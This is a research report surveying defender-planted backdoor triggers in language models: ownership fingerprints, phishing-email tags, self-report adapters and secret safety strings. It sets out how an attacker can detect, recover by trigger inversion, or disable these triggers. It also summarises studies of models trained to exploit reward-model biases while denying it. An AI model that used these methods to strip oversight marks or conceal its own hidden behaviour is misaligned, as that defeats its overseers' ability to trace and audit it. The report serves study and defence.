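# Finding and removing a defender's planted disclosure trigger with backdoor detection tools

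## What a planted disclosure trigger is and how it can be attacked

A backdoor in a language model is a learned association between a pattern in the input, called the trigger, and a change in the model's behaviour, called the payload. The model behaves as usual on other inputs, so ordinary testing seldom finds a backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors as a form of sabotage, in which someone adds altered examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when the trigger appears. Microsoft, whose security researchers have built a tool for finding such models, describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Unlike malware, which is in the code around a model, a backdoor is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

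A developer can plant the same kind of association for a protective purpose. The payload might be a line that names the model's maker, a hidden mark in text that a scammer asked for, or a sign of behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. A trigger whose payload reveals something about the model or its use is called a disclosure trigger. The defender plants the trigger, and the attacker wants to find it or stop it from working. Years of research on sabotage have produced tools for finding and removing backdoors, which the attacker can use.

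### A phrase that makes a model name its maker

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities and planted a backdoor in some of them. When a question opened with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. Models read text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and this phrase is four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. A company could instead train its model to return a fixed line containing the company's name whenever a question opens with this phrase. Without the phrase, the model would answer normally, so a question about the capital of Peru would get the answer Lima. The company would keep the phrase secret. If a rival later downloaded the model, renamed it and sold access to it, the company could send the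 rival's service a question that opens with the phrase and check whether the line comes back.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this in *Backdoor4Good*. In their model-identity task, a secret marker in the system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's text) makes the model output a fixed attribution string. The activation rate, which studies of malicious backdoors call the attack success rate, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. It was 1.00 on all four open models they tested, and the string never appeared on test inputs without the marker.

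They write such a model as a function with two branches:

f(x) = U(x) if the trigger is present in x; f(x) = f₀(x) otherwise.

Here x is the input, f₀(x) is the ordinary output, and U(x) is the response the defender wants, which in the example is the line with the company's name. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for malicious backdoors, but with probability distributions instead of single responses.

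The formula describes an ideal check for the phrase, but the model has to learn that check in training, and the learned version is usually looser. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random fragments of the true trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, while another family of models was much less susceptible. A payload that appears without the exact trigger is called a misactivation. Misactivations are a nuisance for the defender, and they help an attacker, who can set off the payload with a phrase that is nearly right.

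Training pursues both branches at once. The defender collects ordinary examples, each a question with its normal answer, and triggered examples, in which the phrase comes with the question and the wanted response is the payload. The defender then adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

total loss = average loss on ordinary examples + λ × average loss on triggered examples.

The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the wanted response, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. A larger factor λ installs the trigger more firmly but puts everything else the model does at more risk.

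The ordinary examples preserve general skill and also teach the model to name its maker only when the trigger is present. If the training set held only triggered examples, the model could reach a low loss by naming its maker in answer to every question. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, therefore also train on the triggered instructions with the trigger removed and a normal response restored. Khilar adds decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", paired with honest answers, to train the model not to react to half of the phrase.

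This training takes little data or compute. Li and colleagues used 200 examples of each kind and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. For the identity task on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training took about two and a half minutes. On two of their four models, ten to twenty triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation, and lengthening the trigger from five tokens to thirty made little difference.

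### Secret phrases and conditions

A trigger can be a condition that a request meets, rather than a secret phrase. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to put a hidden tag in its output when someone requests a phishing email, a message that lures its reader into clicking a malicious link or giving up sensitive information. A detector can then look for the tag. In the explicit version, the request contains words such as "phishing email"; in the implicit version, it describes such a message without naming it. In both versions, the scammer supplies the trigger by asking for the email, so the defender has no phrase to keep secret but must still hide the tag and the fact that the model adds one.

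Pang and colleagues frame training as a constrained problem. The defender minimises the loss on tagged examples within three limits: the loss on ordinary examples may rise by no more than a small amount ε₁, the weights may move no further than ε₂ from their original values, and the output probabilities may diverge by no more than ε₃. The first limit serves the same purpose as the ordinary examples in the two-part sum. The other two also help hide the trigger, because they leave less to notice for someone who compares the model with an unmarked version. In their experiments, however, Pang and colleagues did not tune the three limits and relied on training methods that tend to keep changes small.

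Finding a trigger phrase means finding a string, whereas finding a trigger condition means working out which requests set off the payload. Anyone who builds a phishing service on a downloaded model can make a fair guess at those requests. Hughes and colleagues include a malicious model with this kind of trigger in their benchmark. It turns negative whenever the conversation concerns one particular famous person, without any special word in the prompt.

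Researchers have called protective backdoors fingerprints (a planted trigger and response by which an owner recognises a model derived from its own), trigger-tag associations, and positive or beneficial backdoors, among other names. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want to retire "positive backdoor" because readers can take it as a promise of safety. They regard the mechanism as value-neutral and propose "secret alignment" for any covert link between a secret trigger and a behaviour meant to enforce a policy. "Disclosure trigger" is narrower, and is only a descriptive label for several otherwise quite different designs. It covers fingerprints that name an owner, tags that expose misuse, and phrases that bring out a hidden behaviour. It excludes passwords that unlock restricted knowledge, although these work in the same way and evidence about them can still be relevant.

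### The exchange of roles

Most tools for finding backdoors come from research on sabotage and were designed for honest users. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, wrote their backdoor scanner, which takes a model and reports whether it contains a backdoor, for people who check models in public repositories for tampering. In that literature, the "attacker" plants the trigger and the "defender" looks for it. These roles are reversed for a disclosure trigger, which the defender plants and the attacker tries to find. To avoid confusion, this report uses "poisoner" for someone who plants a malicious backdoor and "auditor" for someone who looks for one.

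A scanner works only on weights and prompts, so it runs the same computation whatever the reason for planting the trigger. The attacker may even have an easier task than the auditor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who knows neither the trigger phrase nor the payload, whereas a rival who wants to strip the mark from a copied model can guess that the payload will name the maker. An auditor who screens thousands of models also needs a low rate of false alarms, while a rival with one model can follow up a false lead and lose little beyond computing time.

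Tools that work against malicious backdoors may not work against a disclosure trigger. Microsoft reports that its scanner works best on backdoors with one fixed response, and the line with the company's name is such a response. But Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which describes the same example. Only tests on triggers that defenders planted can show how well the scanner finds them.

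### What an attacker may want

The attacker may want to detect the trigger (learn that the model has one), recover it (learn the phrase), or disable it (stop the payload from appearing). These are separate achievements, and studies that report one often report little about the others.

Detection is the easiest attack. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviews a one-page summary of how fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, changed the weights. The backdoor in that test redirects the output to a new host. The summary can point to the new host by showing which tokens became more likely, but it cannot show the trigger. In the running example, an attacker with such a summary might see that the company's name became more likely but learn nothing about the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The attacker may not even need to run a test,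 since a company that hopes to deter copying has a reason to announce that its models carry a mark.

Recovery is harder because of the number of possible phrases. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens. At a million tries a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years. The real search is smaller, because people choose phrases made of words and because approximate triggers often work, but it is still far too large for blind guessing. The published tools therefore look for a signal that narrows the search. An attacker can check a candidate phrase by typing it in and seeing whether the payload appears, so anyone who recovers a trigger has also detected it.

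An attacker can disable the payload without learning the phrase. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied a host who has the weights of a fingerprinted model and knows the published method, but not the random choices behind the secret phrases. One design they attacked came from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), in which a secret string makes the model output its owner's mark. The host made every fingerprint query fail verification, and the model remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers. The attack suppressed the planted response without necessarily erasing the association from the weights, but the outcome is the same for an owner who can only send queries. Nasery and colleagues observe that designers of planted fingerprints had implicitly relied on the secrecy of the phrase to prevent removal,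 and their result undermines that assumption.

When the trigger is a condition, there is no secret phrase to learn, so the point hardly needs an experiment. Pang and colleagues concede that malicious vendors who learn of a defence like theirs can easily remove it by fine-tuning.

Recovering the trigger also does not disable it. Khilar's method identifies a token of the trigger from a certain set of weights, but when Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the activation rate was still 0.97. Evidently, other weights could also produce the payload. Knowing the phrase does help an attacker who runs the model as a service, because the service can then refuse that one input.

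### What an attacker may have

Hughes and colleagues point out that finding a backdoor depends on what the searcher has to work with. The weakest position is black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) adopts this setting for an auditor who has no weights, training data or knowledge of the trigger. The attacker can still detect a backdoor if the payload leaks. Li and Kim had a fingerprinted model generate 2,000 texts from an empty prompt, and the planted response appeared in 0.7% of them. Many commercial services, however, do not accept an empty prompt.

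An attacker limited to queries can realistically recover only very short or guessable triggers. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 single tokens, along with the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the payload. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. Because they had included it among the candidates, the test shows that a trigger is easy to recognize once someone tries it, but not how anyone would find a four-token phrase. A customer cannot disable the trigger, because they cannot change the model. A reseller who passes on another company's answers could at most filter them.

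White-box access, in which the attacker holds the weights and can change them, lets the attacker pursue all three goals. The attacker can run the model without limit, inspect its internal activity and retrain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues use only the model files and aim to detect and recover triggers, not remove them. Access does not guarantee recovery, however. Hughes and colleagues gave their auditor the weights and knowledge of the payload, but no clean model for comparison, and the gradient-based searches they tried never recovered the planted trigger. Disabling a trigger looks easier with white-box access, since the host in the study by Nasery and colleagues had only the weights and the published method.

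An attacker is in the strongest position when they have both the marked model's weights and the base model from which the developer made it. They can then subtract the base weights from the marked ones. The difference contains exactly what the fine-tuning changed, which is the ordinary task and, somewhere within it, the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind to detect backdoors. Khilar goes beyond detection and identifies a trigger token without running the suspect model, using a few clean fine-tunes of the same base.

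Whether an attacker can compare the marked model with a clean one depends partly on the defender. If a company plants its phrase while fine-tuning a public model, an attacker can download the clean base model. In the *Instructional Fingerprinting* design, the publisher releases the marked model instead of the original, so outsiders have no clean model to compare it with. A rival who fine-tunes the marked model can compare the versions before and after, but the earlier one already contains the trigger, so the difference shows mainly the rival's own changes.

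## Defensive triggers that have been built

The defender's choice of design largely determines what an attacker has access to. Some designs put the trigger inside weights that anyone can download, while others keep an essential part of the mechanism on the defender's own computers. Most published success rates come from tests in which nobody tried to find or remove the trigger, so they are best read as upper limits.

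### Marks of ownership

Since 2018, researchers have planted triggers in models to prove ownership. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the practice from image classifiers to language models.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* adapted the practice to models that generate text. The publisher makes ten triggers, each a random string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and vocabulary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten have the same response, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The publisher adds five ordinary instructions for each trigger, making 60 training examples. Marking a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took less than a minute on one GPU. Only the triggers are private, so an attacker searching for one may already know the response it produces.

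An owner who releases a model cannot control how others fine-tune it, so persistence (whether the trigger still works after later training) matters as much as the initial activation rate. To measure it, the researchers marked 11 models, fine-tuned them on common instruction and conversation datasets, and tried the triggers again. The short, rare token "cf", a standard trigger in studies of sabotage, no longer worked on ten of the 11 models. The long random triggers, installed by ordinary full fine-tuning, still activated about 40% of the time on most models.

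Two changes raised this figure. In one version, the publisher trains only the embeddings, the numbers that represent each vocabulary token, together with a small adapter. The publisher releases the model with its new embeddings but keeps the adapter private. To check a suspect model, the publisher combines its embeddings with the adapter and the original values of all the other weights, then enters a trigger. After users' fine-tuning, the activation rate was 100% on all 11 models, and this version did little damage to general ability. But the check requires the suspect model's weights, as *CTCC* (2025), a later paper on fingerprints, points out. A rival who sells access to a copied model has no reason to hand them over.

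The other version needs only queries, so it is the one a company would use to test a rival's service. The publisher puts the trigger into a natural-looking conversation and trains the model to predict the response, but not the trigger's random characters. Across four models and three later training datasets, the activation rate was 100% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 75% in the other. With random sampling, which a commercial service may use, the average rate was between 87.5% and 100%.

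Ordinary inputs never set off the payload in these tests, and inputs that resembled the trigger seldom did. The exceptions were two Llama 2 models fine-tuned on a dataset called Dolly, where similar inputs produced the payload 20% and 36% of the time. When the same two models were fine-tuned on other datasets, the rate was below 1%. How exact a trigger stays may therefore depend on training that the defender doesn't choose or see. The researchers also checked for leaks by generating 2,000 texts without a trigger from each of four marked models, and found the payload in only one text.

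*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several later designs, all of which still rely on a planted trigger. One builds the trigger from tokens that were rare in the model's training data, so that the mark disturbs less of what the model has learned. Another, Chain&Hash, uses cryptographic techniques to choose the fingerprints, and a third hides the ownership information inside a response that reads normally.

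Besides the model-identity trigger, which goes in the system prompt, the benchmark by Li and colleagues has triggers that switch on refusals, a fixed writing style, or access to medical answers. Across four models and four tasks, they report an average activation rate of 0.97 with the trigger and below 0.02 without it. The 16 individual results they list for activation with the trigger average slightly higher, at about 0.985, and the lowest is 0.82, for the access trigger on Gemma 2.

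Li and colleagues conclude that the triggers leave general ability intact, and most of their results support this. However, Qwen 2.5 scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on a test of classifying reviews as positive or negative, depending on which trigger they had installed. Differences of that size suggest that a trigger can lower performance on particular tasks even when the model seems normal overall.

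Li and colleagues also tested persistence by fine-tuning the marked models further. Most triggers survived training on general instructions, which resembled the data used to install them, but training on code weakened several. When a trigger faded, the payload stopped appearing, rather than appearing at the wrong times. Triggers lasted best when later training left the system prompt alone, and faded when the new data contained competing system instructions. They therefore recommend the method for deployments where someone controls the system prompt.

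That condition is awkward for an ownership mark because a rival who copies the model chooses both the later training data and the system prompt, while the company checking the copy can often write only the user's message. The model-identity trigger shows that the mechanism works, but the conversation-style fingerprint is more practical for catching a copied model.

A defender might also want several triggers in one model, for example one for ownership and one for misuse. When Li and colleagues installed all four of their triggers together, each still activated almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 2, the identity trigger still worked, but the access trigger became much less reliable. Interference between triggers seems to depend on the model, so a defender would have to test each combination.

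### Marks on misuse

A fingerprint works only when its owner queries the model. Pang and colleagues designed their phishing tag for a defender who never queries the model and sees only the emails it produced. In their scenario, a company trains the trigger and tag into a model before releasing the weights. A criminal vendor then downloads the model and builds a phishing service on it, and a mail filter looks for the tag in incoming messages.

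The simplest tag is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, placed after "Dear" or "Subject". A filter can find it with a plain text search. The search took less than a second on the test emails, while a detector that used a language model to judge each message took between five and seven and a half minutes. A subtler tag is a slight shift in word choice. To detect it, the defender runs the email through both the marked and the unmarked model and compares the probabilities they assign to the text. This method caught close to 80% of phishing emails in some settings, but it was hundreds of times slower than the text search, and Pang and colleagues do not consider it practical at scale.

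They compared three ways of training the model to add the zero-width tag. Supervised training on tagged examples worked almost perfectly when the request contained the words "phishing email". The model tagged nearly all phishing emails and almost no ordinary ones. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, was less stable. On Llama 3, it produced a model that tagged more than 80% of ordinary emails. The third method rewarded the model for adding the tag at the right time and exceeded 90% accuracy on both kinds of email when the adapter was large enough.

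When the request described a phishing email without using the term, the models with supervised training, which had been nearly perfect, tagged at most 14% of the phishing emails and sometimes fewer than 1%. They had evidently learned to react to the words rather than the purpose of the request. The reward-trained models tagged between 29% and 55%.

Preference training seems to do far better here, with 82% to 99% on Llama 3, but that combination of model and method also tagged most ordinary emails, and a model that tags nearly everything will also tag disguised phishing. The results on Llama 2 (44% to 92%) and Qwen 2.5 (35% to 43%) are probably more informative. Pang and colleagues' headline detection rate of over 90% therefore applies mainly to users who explicitly ask for a phishing email. A careful criminal might avoid the phrase even without knowing that the model contains a trigger.

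### Reports of hidden behaviour

Some developers want a model to disclose what it has learned to do, including things it denies when asked directly. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a second "honest persona" for this purpose and stores it in a LoRA adapter. The model first answers the user with the adapter switched off. The developer then switches the adapter on and appends a trigger, made up of a special token and a short instruction to review the answer. The model writes a review ending in PASS or FAIL, which the system deletes before the conversation continues. Because the adapter is off while the model answers, it cannot affect what the user receives.

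The training data had to contain misbehaviour that a reader could not easily spot in the answer. A stronger model wrote each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. If the task was to review a user's essay, the second prompt might ask the model to avoid upsetting the user. The stronger model then reviewed each answer, knowing which prompt had produced it. Dietz and colleagues hoped the adapter would learn to draw on the model's internal state, since the answer alone did not show which prompt had been used.

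They tested the method on a public replication of a model that Anthropic had built for auditing exercises. Anthropic's researchers had invented a set of biases and attributed them to a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. They trained the language model to exploit these biases and to deny doing so. With the adapter, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%. Without the adapter, it flagged none.

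Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% with a baseline of nearly 0%, but these figures measure different things. Half of the test answers were clean, so a model that never flags anything has an overall accuracy of 50%. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same answers without special training is a more demanding comparison. It flagged 46% of the exploitative answers and reached 72% accuracy overall, so many of the supposedly invisible faults were visible in the text. The adapter still did much better, although Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four instructions.

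A member of the project team later removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The trained adapter was essential, but ordinary follow-up questions from the user worked at least as well as the special token and the change of persona. Training with these questions reached 95.2% accuracy on held-out examples after one and a half passes through the data, while the original format needed four passes to reach 92.9%. Leaving out the written review and training only on the PASS or FAIL verdict made no consistent difference.

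The same follow-up raises doubts about how much the method discloses. An adapter trained on a clean Llama model, which had never learned to exploit the biases, detected the exploitative answers about as well as one trained on the test model. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from judging the text, which an outside reviewer with the right training could also do. The test model's reviews did sometimes name a fictional Oxford study from its training, and 10.8% of them mentioned "reward", compared with 0.5% of the clean model's. These are real disclosures, but the headline accuracy does not measure them.

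Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use no trigger string in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned several hundred versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across these versions so that each would describe its own behaviour when asked a general question about anything unusual it does. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same kind of question.

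The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so its first guess may have been right less often. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once.

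Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that a simulated customer had fine-tuned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. In 57.8% of runs, the five most likely behaviours on a list compiled from the models' answers included a correct one. The answers included the backdoor's payload, which was that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but never its trigger, the cipher.

The method's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that a model without any special behaviour tends to describe one from the adapter's training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, later tested the method on seven hidden behaviours, and the rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where the rate was near zero, more than 95% of the answers described behaviours that the model did not have. Their alternative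 trains a separate adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. It produced correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly half as many invented behaviours, but it requires access to that data.

### Secret triggers for safety and access

Two other designs use secret triggers without disclosing anything about the model. They are relevant because defenders chose the triggers to be hard to guess and both let the model stay on the provider's servers.

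*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes BackdoorAlign, a defense against customers removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through an online service. The provider adds a few examples of safe refusals to the customer's training data, each beginning with a secret string of 150 random tokens. The provider then puts the same string, which the customer never sees, before every request to the fine-tuned model.

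Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, after which it answered 95% of harmful test questions. Adding 11 safe examples without the secret string reduced this to 35%. Adding the same examples with the string instead reduced it to 3.6%, close to the original model's 3.3%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of the improvement also came from the string, but the model still answered 15% of the harmful questions, compared with 5% before the harmful training.

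In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a secret string of ten random tokens as a password. Using examples from an online forum where patients consult doctors, they trained a model to answer medical questions fully when the prompt contained the string and to refuse them otherwise. They report that the string controlled access effectively and that the model remained useful for other questions. Unlike the provider's string in BackdoorAlign, this one must be given to every authorised user, and any of them could share it.

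### Who holds the weights, and what has to stay secret

The table sorts the designs by what the attacker has in the setting each was built for. For the two reporting methods, the attacker is whoever wants the model's hidden behaviour to stay hidden.

| Design | What activates it, and who holds that | Does the attacker hold weights that contain the trigger? | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
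| *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, query version | Random-looking phrases; the publisher | Yes | The phrases |
| *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, adapter version | Phrases and a private adapter; the publisher | Only in part, because the publisher keeps the adapter | The phrases and the adapter |
| Li and colleagues, identity task | A marker in the system prompt; the model's owner | Yes, if the owner releases the model or someone copies it | The marker |
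| Pang and colleagues | A request for a phishing email; anyone | Yes | The tag and its existence |
| Wang and colleagues | A random string; the provider | No | The string |
| Liu and colleagues | A random string; the provider and authorised users | No, if the provider runs the model | The string |
| Dietz and colleagues | An adapter and a review instruction; the developer | No | No phrase, since ordinary questions also work |
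| Shenoy and colleagues | An adapter and an ordinary question; the auditor | No | Nothing, since the adapters are public |

The designs that expose the trigger to an attacker do so because their purpose requires it. An ownership mark has to be in the copied model, and a phishing tag has to be in the model the criminal runs. Both also depend on a secret, which is the trigger for the ownership mark and the payload for the phishing tag.

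The two reporting methods avoid this exposure because the defender attaches the adapter afterwards, but they require access to the weights of the model under examination. A company can use an adapter to audit a model it holds, but cannot use one to make a copy running behind a rival's service output its maker's name. For that, the company still needs a trigger inside the weights of the rival's copy.

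## Recovering a trigger by optimisation

A rival who holds a copied model can search it for the ownership trigger, usually by trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger by searching for an input that produces the backdoor's payload. The searcher chooses a score for how strongly a candidate input produces the payload, then repeatedly changes the candidate to improve the score. Researchers first did this with image classifiers. Text proved much harder, and the first searches that reliably returned a planted phrase date from 2025 and 2026.

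### The original method for images

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) studies models that assign each image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A poisoner might train such a model to label any image "4" when it has a small white square in the corner. Getting a model to label an arbitrary image "4" normally requires changing many pixels, but in the backdoored model, changing the few pixels in the square is enough. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the chosen label can find, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model assign it to all images, then check whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

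The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each label y, the auditor looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average loss(y, f(x′)) + λ × |m|,

where f is the model, the average runs over a set of clean images, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The first term falls as more images receive the label y, and the second keeps the change small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the change still works on more than 99% of the images. Because colours and mask values vary continuously, the auditor can use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small adjustment to each value would affect the total and moves every value in the direction that lowers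 it.

This gives one mask size per label. Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 68 and 70. The median size is 60.5, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 8.15. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by this number. The first label's index is 48.5 / 8.15, or about 5.9. The test flags labels that have unusually small masks and an index above 2, so it flags the first label. The next smallest mask, 52, has an index of about 1. The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly changes them. The same outlier would raise an ordinary standard deviation to about 16, which would make the first label look less unusual.

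In the experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The test identified the right label each time, although in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 that the backdoor did not target.

The recovered changes worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted triggers, but differed from them. For the digit model, the recovered mask had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the original. In another model the sizes were 311 and 3,481, and the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may not learn the exact shape of its trigger, and say that the search discards any pixels the payload does not need. An auditor can accept such a substitute because it still exposes the backdoor and its label, but it may not be enough for someone who wants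 to know a company's secret phrase.

### Why text is harder

Tokens are discrete, so an optimiser can't change one slightly, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Gradient descent on text therefore tends to end at a point between tokens, which doesn't correspond to any text that could be typed.

A language model also has no short list of labels to search through. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. An auditor who does not know the payload cannot run a separate trigger search for each. Even if the payload is known, the trigger has to make the model produce every token in order, after many different prompts.

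Finally, many strings can produce the same output. For example, a model will usually repeat a sentence containing the company's name if asked to. A search that rewards only the output may therefore return a request of this kind instead of "Quartz ledger:".

One response to the first problem is relaxed token search. At each position, the searcher gives every token in the vocabulary a weight and feeds the model the weighted mixture. The weights vary continuously, so gradient descent works, and the searcher gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. DBS and GBDA both work this way. GCG, another well-known method, keeps real tokens throughout. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best.

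Shen and colleagues adapted five such methods for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload, by searching for both together. In one test, they planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The four methods they ran on it ended with a loss of about 4.5, far above the 0.1 for the true trigger and payload. Across a larger set of models, the five methods separated backdoored models from clean ones with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

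### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that made the task easier by giving participants the payloads. The organisers fine-tuned a model to produce 100 payload strings, each of which had ten triggers. Participants received the weights, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them as training material, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

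The organisers scored the submitted strings on how well they forced the model to produce the payload and on how closely they matched the planted triggers, which was called recall. The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 on the first measure, but the best recall score was 0.167. Recall in this competition measured overlapping sequences of words, so that score does not mean that the team found one trigger in six. Random sentences in the style of the training triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlap, so participants learned almost nothing about the planted phrases.

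The searches failed because the planted triggers were often not the strings that produced the payload most strongly. Participants who made small changes to a planted phrase easily found stronger triggers, so optimising harder led away from the planted phrase. The organisers trained the final models to respond more specifically to the planted triggers, which helped a little. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other scoring functions, but none singled out the planted phrases.

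Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, restates this gap for the competition's 1.4-billion-parameter model and suggests that it grows with model size, though this remains a hypothesis. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, focus on verifying candidate strings once they have been found. They test each string with reworded prompts and deliberate alterations to distinguish planted triggers from other strings that produce the same behaviour, and they consider this stage critical.

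### Searches that return the planted phrase

A group at Penn State University made the main advance since the competition. They reason that a poisoner picks an innocuous trigger, whereas most accidental triggers produce the payload because of their meaning. For example, if the payload is the label "positive" for a film review, "magnificent" will produce it in any model. An auditor should therefore look for strings that produce the payload but whose meaning doesn't suggest it.

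Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, first tried this on FLAN-T5 small, a small language model they had trained to label film reviews. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in five copies and left five clean. Their search scores every single token, keeps the best 20, extends each with every other token, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats this until the candidates are three tokens long. The score penalises candidates whose internal representations in the model resemble those of genuine examples of the payload label. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored copies. The paper lists three-token results for two of those copies, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". An attacker with a shortlist like this could test each candidate by typing it into the model.

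Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, refined the penalty. Their score for a candidate z and payload label t, where lower is better, is

J(z) = M(z) + λ × C(z).

M(z) is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of label t, averaged over clean examples with z added. It is low when z pushes the model towards t. C(z) measures how closely, in one of the model's internal layers, the direction in which z moves an example matches the direction from that example to genuine examples of label t. "Magnificent" has a low M but a high C, while a neutral trigger is low on both. In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked 830th of about 30,000 tokens by M alone and second when C was added as a penalty.

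They then tested ten backdoored copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics. The trigger was three tokens long, so there were 30 tokens to find across the ten copies. The search recovered all 30 with one method of poisoning and 25 with another. DBS recovered one token with the first method and none with the second, and GBDA recovered none with either. The search is much slower than DBS. On a much smaller model, a full search took about 1,400 minutes on one GPU, compared with eight for DBS.

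These models could answer only with a label from a short list, as in the original work on images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) later moved closer to free text in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, planting triggers that made a model write a long summary when the user had asked for a short one. The payload was therefore the length of the response rather than any particular text. The search looked for strings that lengthened the summary, with a penalty for resembling a request for length. On four models with up to 12 billion parameters, it recovered between 24 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens. Without the penalty, it recovered between 7 and 19, and its top candidates for single tokens included "Expanded" and "Detailed". Detection was less reliable, because the method also flagged up to three in ten clean models.

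These results are much better than the competition's, but the triggers were also easier. The competition's model held 1,000 triggers, many of them whole sentences. The Penn State group mostly planted one short English phrase per model and searched only English tokens. That search would miss the fingerprints in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which mix classical Chinese with Japanese names. An attacker could search all tokens instead, which for Qwen3 would roughly triple the work.

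Building the phrase token by token keeps the cost manageable. If scoring every single token takes time T and the search keeps ten candidates at each step, a trigger of J tokens takes about

T × (1 + 10 × (2 + 3 + … + J)).

For the four tokens of "Quartz ledger:", this comes to 91T. On an 8-billion-parameter model, where Li and colleagues measured T at 12 to 17 minutes, the search would take between 18 and 26 hours on one GPU. Tuning the search would add a little more than twice that time, bringing the total to days, whereas trying every four-token string would take 185,000 years. Other methods could shorten the search. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues first extract memorised training examples from the model, and Khilar's analysis of the weights could supply one token as a starting point.

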